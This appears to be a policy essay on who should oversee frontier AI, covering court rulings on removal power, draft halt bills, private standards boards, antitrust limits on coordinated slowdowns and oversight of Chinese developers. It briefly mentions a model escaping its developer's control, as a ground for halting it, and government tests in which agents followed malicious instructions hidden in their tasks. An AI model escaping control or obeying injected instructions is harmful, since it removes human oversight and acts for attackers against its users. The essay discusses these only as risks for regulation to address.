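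There is a respectable case for presidential control. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, argued that a president who directs the agencies makes them more energetic and responsive to the public. Voters know who the president is but can hardly name the officials who write most regulations. Speed also matters for AI. If someone discovers that a new model can help attack hospitals, the government can't spend a year consulting on a rule.

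Kagan's argument depends on voters being able to see what the president has done, so it offers little support for a confidential letter or an unpublished test. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) argued that Kagan was right about the benefits and wrong about the risks, and proposed making the White House's review of regulations more public. Urgency is a reason to act first and explain soon afterwards, but it doesn't justify never explaining.

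### What the Constitution allows

The Supreme Court has made it much harder to create an AI regulator whose leaders the president can't dismiss, which would be the obvious remedy. On 29 June 2026, the day before Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it created dozens of agencies led by commissioners with protected terms.

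Formally, the decision covers only that commission. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the Court's view, officials exercise executive power whenever they write binding rules for private companies, judge cases against them or sue them. A useful AI regulator would do at least one of these. In a separate case, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their removal protection because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new agency would lack.

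An earlier case, *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), limits attempts to put more distance between a regulator and the president. It concerned the board that oversees company auditors. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court held that two layers of protection left the president too little control, and struck down the board members' protection. The commissioners' protection now looks unsafe as well. The board is legally a private corporation, but both sides accepted that it counted as part of the government. Calling an AI regulator "private" wouldn't protect its members from dismissal if government officials appointed them and gave their decisions the force of law.

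A truly private regulator has the opposite problem. FINRA tried to expel the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, which would have forced the firm to close its securities business. Alpine argued that Congress can't give a private body such power unless a government agency has the final say. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found this argument likely to succeed on expulsion, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. According to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, the court distinguished expulsion from other penalties because a later review can't revive a company that has already closed.

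This was a preliminary ruling about one penalty, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so FINRA otherwise works as before (Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*). SAFA, the private body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan, wouldn't face the same objection as long as developers could leave it. If Congress made membership compulsory, though, SAFA would probably need an agency's approval before it shut a developer out of the market, and the president could pressure the people giving that approval. American law therefore makes it difficult to create a regulator that can compel every developer while staying independent of the White House.

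The Congressional Research Service lists some partial remedies. Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or require a majority large enough that at least one commissioner from the other party must agree. Either rule would make it harder for a president to use the agency against a disfavoured company. Neither would do much to protect the public from a president who wanted no enforcement, since he could stop the agency from working by dismissing enough commissioners. In January 2025 the National Labor Relations Board lost the quorum it needed to decide cases after Trump dismissed one of its members.

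The president does not control federal judges, who keep their posts for life, or state officials, who answer to their own governors, legislatures and voters. Two of the main proposals of autumn 2026 relied on one or the other.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

Days before the June letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block a model with unacceptable risks, along with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill along these lines. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describe how a halt would work:

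- Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer and its models. They would have to report an imminent risk of the kinds in the bill within 72 hours.
- Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend it.
- The judge could do so only if a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent, and would probably cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.
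- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

If Commerce had needed a judge's order in June, it would have had to present its evidence about Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic could have responded. The judge might have kept technical details secret but would normally have given reasons. Sceptical outsiders could then have considered those reasons instead of relying on two conflicting statements, and rivals would have learned roughly what kind of fault justifies a halt.

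The thresholds suit developers much better than the public. If a model helped with network attacks in 40 out of 100 attempts, like the flawed model discussed earlier, that would be alarming, but it would be hard to prove that somebody was about to use it to cause a billion dollars in damage. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics doubted the government could ever use the power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would also let the government halt dangerous models. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

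California took the opposite approach. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. The group included Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise regulatory markets. Under the recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors.

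An emergency power like this would protect the public when a court would act too slowly. It would also give a governor the kind of power that Commerce used in June, and governors also have political allies and opponents. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations. The power's effects will depend largely on how a law defines an emergency and how long an order can last before an independent review.

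The European Commission already has comparable powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply, but it must first tell the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A published law sets out these powers and procedures, which is a large improvement on a confidential letter. But the Commission both investigates and decides, and it is a political body, so an American developer might suspect it of being gentler with European companies.

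| Arrangement | Who can stop a model | What they must show | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls in June 2026 | Commerce Department | A national-security concern, with no published threshold | A lawsuit afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk above the bill's thresholds | The judge, before any halt |
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Still for lawmakers to settle |
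| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | The Court of Justice, afterwards |

A short halt should need less evidence than a long one. Suppose a halt costs a developer $20 million a day, and a newly discovered fault might let criminals do $2 billion of damage. A three-day halt costs $60 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 3%. A 19-day halt, as long as Anthropic's, costs $380 million and is worthwhile only if the chance is above 19%. These figures are invented, but they support letting officials act quickly on weak evidence, as long as their orders expire within days unless a judge extends them. Federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, but these normally last no more than 14 days.

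A time limit of this kind binds the government as well as the company. So does a deadline for reviewing a model before release, because it prevents officials from punishing a developer by delaying its application indefinitely. In the talks over the draft order in May, technology companies reportedly pushed to cut the review from 90 days to 14. But the FDA historian Carpenter and two colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the analysis. An AI regulator could avoid some of the deadline pressure if it could extend a review once and had to publish its reasons.

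Appeals, published criteria and deadlines work only if officials have no easier route to the same result. Commerce could run its safety reviews properly and still send another export-control letter. The bar on other agencies in Anthropic's draft is meant to close off such routes, and developers may value it more than any other part of the bill. The public has less reason to like it, since an agency that discovered a danger Commerce had ignored could not act. A better version might let any agency bring its evidence to the same judge.

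### A private standards board or a new agency

On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, took the post as a warning. He argued that since *Slaughter*, any federal AI regulator would work for the president, who could dismiss its head at will. He wrote that only the Federal Reserve is exempt, which goes further than the Court did, but he is probably right about a new AI agency. He proposed that a private board write the standards and independent auditors check whether developers meet them.

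Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that most of the necessary machinery exists. Developers publish safety frameworks, and Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses of AI has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But companies can't provide independent confirmation that they did what they said. California will register auditors, but they still need a written standard to audit against.

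His model is accounting. The professional bodies that founded an international standards committee in 1973 ran it as a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee, with full-time members who gave up their positions in accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

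A board like this would satisfy developers in several ways. No president could dismiss its members, rivals would have no seats on it, and one set of standards could serve many countries. But the original relied heavily on the state. It began as a club and became independent because a government regulator refused to deal with it otherwise, and companies follow its standards because the law requires them to. Without similar pressure, an AI board might never become independent.

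Governments have also pressured private accounting boards into changing their rules, despite having no power to dismiss the boards' members. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European officials threatened to override an international rule that was forcing banks to report losses. The international board quickly relaxed the rule without its usual consultation. The American board loosened its own rules on valuing assets the following April, three weeks after members of Congress had berated its chairman at a hearing. AI companies are at least as important to their governments as banks are, so a private AI board would probably come under the same pressure.

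Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. They compare American technology policy to software that has been patched too many times, because the government keeps applying old laws to problems they weren't written for, such as using export controls on a chatbot. Their agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency. It would also protect personal data and encourage competition, because AI developers depend on markets for data and cloud computing that Congress never properly regulated.

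For the public, an agency has clear advantages over a private board. It could compel evidence, it would normally have to consult before making rules, and courts could review its decisions. But it would have trouble keeping the public's trust. Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in the government's handling of AI moved in opposite directions after the presidency changed hands, and their confidence in an agency under the president's control would probably do the same. The agency's broad powers would also be a risk for developers, because a president who wanted to punish a company could have the agency question its safety tests, use of personal data and contracts all at once.

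The two proposals could be combined. Gadinis's board would write standards, and an agency would make developers follow them. Only the agency would need legal power. It could adopt or reject a standard but not rewrite it, and would have to publish its reasons for any rejection. A president could still dismiss the agency's head for enforcing a standard against a friendly company. But the standard and the auditors' findings would be public, so voters and rival developers could see what enforcement the president had stopped.

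## Developers left outside and the limits set by competition law

A standard that binds every developer can still favour the few who wrote it. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei asked Washington to let rival companies coordinate on safety, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to restrict supply or fix prices. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepted that AI was risky and needed guardrails, but he objected to a few dominant companies writing the rules for everyone while also deciding how fast the technology should advance.

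Gomez compared the plan to the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC designated three agencies whose ratings would count under its capital rules, but it never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, because the few the SEC had added had merged. The agencies then gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. This history is a good argument for publishing how auditors can qualify, since SAFA is supposed to certify them. It is a weaker argument for having more auditors, because the incumbents' ratings became more generous as Fitch took business from them.

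Cohere's attacks on Silicon Valley may also be good marketing, since its merger with the German company Aleph Alpha would create a transatlantic developer worth around $20 billion (Fortune, 2026). But Cohere doesn't reject oversight. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, and in November it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to permit some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports Gomez's view that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. A company like this would probably accept strict rules from a public body that had given it a proper hearing.

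### Open-weight developers

Some developers object to the content of the rules as well. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it. Its developer can't switch it off or see what users do with it. A company that runs its models on its own servers could comply with a rule requiring developers to monitor users and suspend a faulty model, but an open-weight developer could not.

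The unpublished federal testing framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Nolan reported that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles. But customers might prefer closed models that the government had "approved", and companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

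SAFA might begin in much the same way. The planners did not expect to assess Meta and many open-source developers in the first round, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. SAFA's standards could still apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that these developers would then face a barrier they had not helped to design.

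Some open-weight developers are large, however. Meta has released several open-weight models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the proposed standards body (Scripps News, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta can easily afford an audit, so its objections deserve less sympathy than those of a university group with the same technical problem.

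Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups and academic systems and put open-source representatives on the board. An exemption for start-ups would be easy to abuse, because a new company can have enormous resources. Nolan reported in August that four senior Google researchers were founding a company called Discovery Loop, with investment from Google's parent, Alphabet, and at least a year's use of its computing power. Such a company could train a dangerous model long before it looked like an established business.

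A single open-source seat would give these developers early warning of a bad rule but not enough votes to stop it. A different way to comply might help them more. Nobody can recall a published model, so an overseer could require stricter tests before release in place of monitoring afterwards. The tests could include retraining the model to remove its safeguards, since users could do the same. Some open-weight models would fail tests that a closed model passed, but the difference would reflect a real danger. An overseer that required every developer to control its users would effectively ban open weights without having to justify the ban.

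### What a fixed audit cost does to a small developer

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can benefit from an expensive rule that it also has to follow. If the rule costs competitors proportionately more, they may have to raise prices or leave the market, and the company may gain more from the weaker competition than it spends on compliance.

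Suppose every frontier developer needs an annual audit that costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. If the smaller developer closed and the larger one gained half of its sales at a 50% profit margin, the larger one would make an extra $25 million a year in profit, more than its own audit costs. These figures and those in the table are illustrative.

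| Developer's annual revenue | Everyone pays for its own audit | Only developers above $500 million need an audit | Everyone has an audit, and a levy on revenue pays for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million (0.1%) | $20 million (0.1%) | $56.9 million (0.28%) |
| $1 billion | $20 million (2%) | $20 million (2%) | $2.8 million (0.28%) |
| $100 million | $20 million (20%) | Nothing | $0.3 million (0.28%) |

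The revenue threshold protects the smallest developer, but leaves nobody inspecting that developer's model. The threshold also gives a growing company a reason to keep its revenue just below $500 million, because crossing it would immediately cost the company 4% of its revenue. With the levy, auditors inspect all three developers and none pays a crippling share. The largest pays nearly three times the cost of its own audit, and could reasonably complain about subsidising its competitors. In return, it would learn whether they were following the rules, which should be worth something to a company that says it can't slow down alone.

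An overseer could therefore decide whom to inspect by how capable their models are, and who pays by revenue. A 30-day review would still hurt a company with one important product more than a company with ten. Nolan also reported that the federal framework would limit employees' use of their own company's model during its review, so a small company might have little else to work on. An overseer with too few staff could at least make sure that small developers didn't wait behind several models from a large one.

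### What competition law lets rivals do together

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They usually judge others under the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it. EU law forbids agreements that restrict competition, and mentions those that limit technical development. Such an agreement can still be lawful if it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition.

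| What rivals do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about attacks, faults and defences | Usually lawful if it leaves out prices, costs and business plans | Usually lawful on similar terms |
| Write a safety standard | Usually lawful if the process is fair and doesn't exclude a rival without good reason | Normally lawful if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access is on fair terms |
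| Agree to delay releases or slow development | High risk, even with a good motive | High risk unless the agreement meets the four conditions |

The best American guide to sharing information is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that it covers technical information about threats and defences, which resembles reports of AI incidents or model vulnerabilities. Discussions of release dates, training budgets or new capabilities are much riskier. Some warnings contain both kinds of information. If a developer told its rivals that a particular training step had broken its safeguards, the rivals could avoid the same fault but might also work out what product the developer was planning. A neutral body could remove the details that hint at the product before passing on the warning.

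Standard-setting becomes risky when competitors control the vote. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988, concerned a private association whose electrical code many governments adopted as law. A manufacturer proposed that the code allow plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies claimed that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire, but the Court ruled that they were not immune from an antitrust claim over packing the meeting. SAFA's founders could face a similar claim if members they had chosen adopted a test that only closed models could pass.

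An agreement to slow down is the hardest to defend. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Amodei's argument for pacing is uncomfortably similar, since he thinks competition is one reason companies develop AI too quickly.

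Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes agreements to prevent a catastrophe can increase output and promote competition. He relied on the "ancillary restraints" doctrine, which allows a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. If three developers were jointly testing their models for a new danger, a promise not to release them until the tests ended would have a good chance of being allowed under this doctrine. A promise to train nothing larger for six months, with no joint work attached, would have a much worse chance. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge similarly criticized the companies' language, saying they should have talked about developing safety protocols together and treated slower releases as a consequence.

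Two European cases show that the legality of an agreement between rivals depends partly on what they agree to do. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement by manufacturers of almost all the washing machines sold in the EU to stop making the least efficient ones. Buyers lost some cheap models but saved on electricity. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. AI developers could therefore have a better case for agreeing on a minimum level of safety than for agreeing that nobody needs to exceed it. The second agreement would weaken competition on safety, which gives both competition officials and the public a reason to object.

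### Why a board of competitors needs supervision

Giving an official-looking board control of the rules may not free a company from these limits, as *North Carolina Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) shows. The state board that regulated dentistry in North Carolina had eight members, six of whom were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When people who weren't dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them to stop.

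The board argued that, as a state agency, it shared the states' immunity from federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates has immunity only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not participate in the market itself.

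SAFA would have an even weaker claim to immunity, because no state would have given it any authority. A federal body would rely on a separate doctrine. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let a stock exchange fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise the rates. SAFA would have no equivalent of the SEC supervising it, and informal encouragement from officials would not be a substitute. 李 writes that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. But in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that officials knew of and approved it.

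The ruling on dentists also matters for the working groups that California's SB 813 creates, which include engineers from competing AI companies. These groups only advise a state agency, but if the agency routinely adopted their proposals without reading them carefully, a developer that lost business as a result could argue that its competitors were really making the decisions.

Small developers and sceptical members of the public would want such a supervisor anyway. Supervision could also protect the large developers from lawsuits over rules they had helped to write, which may be the strongest reason for SAFA's founders to want a public authority to oversee them.

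### The argument over an antitrust waiver

American companies had little official guidance on collaborating with competitors when this argument began. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines in December 2024. The Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt* (2026)). In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was asked about a joint effort by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies copying their models. He would not discuss the case but said his team monitored that kind of cooperation (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

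In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies could begin work without one. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, because in his view they are asking for barriers to protect them from challengers (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Two days later Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the division was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said that none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*).

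Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. This was a much larger request than asking for permission to hold certain conversations, and it would do more to justify Ferguson's suspicion.

The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of several antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents,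 but their answers are notable because one might expect its panel to sympathize with the companies.

An important weakness of guidance is that it doesn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that this would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous, but object to what Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes as a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint.

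The plaintiffs will find it hard to prove an agreement from this evidence. A company can praise a proposal without promising to carry it out. Amodei did pledge to slow Anthropic's development of frontier models, according to Perfil, and Stan reports that Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. But each company may lawfully decide to slow down by itself, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had agreed to do so. A signed agreement to keep every model's perplexity above a certain level, which OpenAI's chief scientist later suggested, would be much stronger evidence. Even a weak case is expensive to defend, and plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

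Congress has reduced the antitrust risk for some joint projects. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a qualifying research venture normally owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, and courts must apply the rule of reason. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that existing protections would only partly cover a slowdown.

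Rivals can, however, lobby together for a law that restricts them all, even if it would hurt their competitors. If Congress set a limit on the pace of development, each developer would be following the law and would not need an agreement with the others. So developers can probably share warnings and work on standards now, but they would be much safer leaving limits on pace to Congress. The legislative process would also give Cohere and open-weight developers a chance to argue against a limit before it took effect, although they would have less influence in Washington than Google.

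### Chinese developers

Hassabis's rules would cover Chinese models too, but TechCentral pointed out that he did not explain how an American body would make developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit theirs. This also matters to American developers, because if an agreement takes effect only once every serious competitor has joined, one Chinese company could block it by refusing to join.

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to AI and not from technological barriers, and he released the company's latest model as open source. Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's essay, partly because it mentioned slowing China's progress. According to Tom's Hardware, China Daily compared the plan to a club that had written its rules before saying who was invited. Premier Li Qiang had made a milder version of the complaint in July 2025, warning that AI could become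 an exclusive game for a few countries and companies and proposing a global cooperation organisation.

Despite these statements, Chinese developers may still accept some kinds of oversight. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the commitments were voluntary, and signing them did not involve opening Zhipu's systems to Americans. Even Cohere's idea of a wider group may not include China. Gomez told Fortune that leaders at the G7 summit in June largely agreed that democratic countries need to coordinate their standards.

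A jurisdiction can reach foreign developers by making access to a valuable market depend on compliance. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that supply models in the EU. On 10 November Australia announced that it would legislate to require all frontier AI companies that wish to operate there to adopt security controls, undergo independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the government had not yet said which companies or models would be covered.

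China has admitted American inspectors before to keep its companies' access to US markets. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented the US audit regulator from fully inspecting the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in those companies' shares if the obstruction continued for three years. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed, which suggests that they probably had real access.

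Chinese companies needed American investors, but a developer that gives away its model may not need American customers. The United States could forbid cloud companies from hosting an unapproved model, which would keep many law-abiding businesses from using it. A criminal could still download the model from elsewhere. The ban might therefore prevent accidents in ordinary use but do little against deliberate attacks. It might also protect American developers from cheap competition, and a Chinese developer would naturally suspect that this was its real purpose.

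Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's inspections. The United States and the EU do this for many drug factories, so companies don't have to be inspected by both. A Chinese developer would find this route much easier to accept because it could keep its secrets within China. But each side has to trust the other's inspectors. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, China grounded the aircraft two days before the American regulator that had certified it did. If officials could lose confidence so quickly in a regulator with decades of experience, they are unlikely to rely on a new AI institute in a rival country.

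Open weights partly get around the problem, because an overseer can test a published model without its developer's permission. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre published the results of tests it had run on DeepSeek models using its own computers. It found that AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American superiority, which gave Chinese developers little reason to see the testers as neutral. The tests also came too late to stop the models' release and could not show how DeepSeek had trained them.

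It might be easier to start with a few tests that the American and Chinese governments had chosen together. Each developer could bring an unreleased model to a secure site in a third country, where a team from both sides would run the tests and take away only the results. Neither side would have to recognise the other's institute or hand over its weights. A developer could still bring a safer model than the one it planned to use. If it later published the weights, the inspectors could check them against a cryptographic hash of the model they had tested. To check a closed model, they would need access to the company's own computers.
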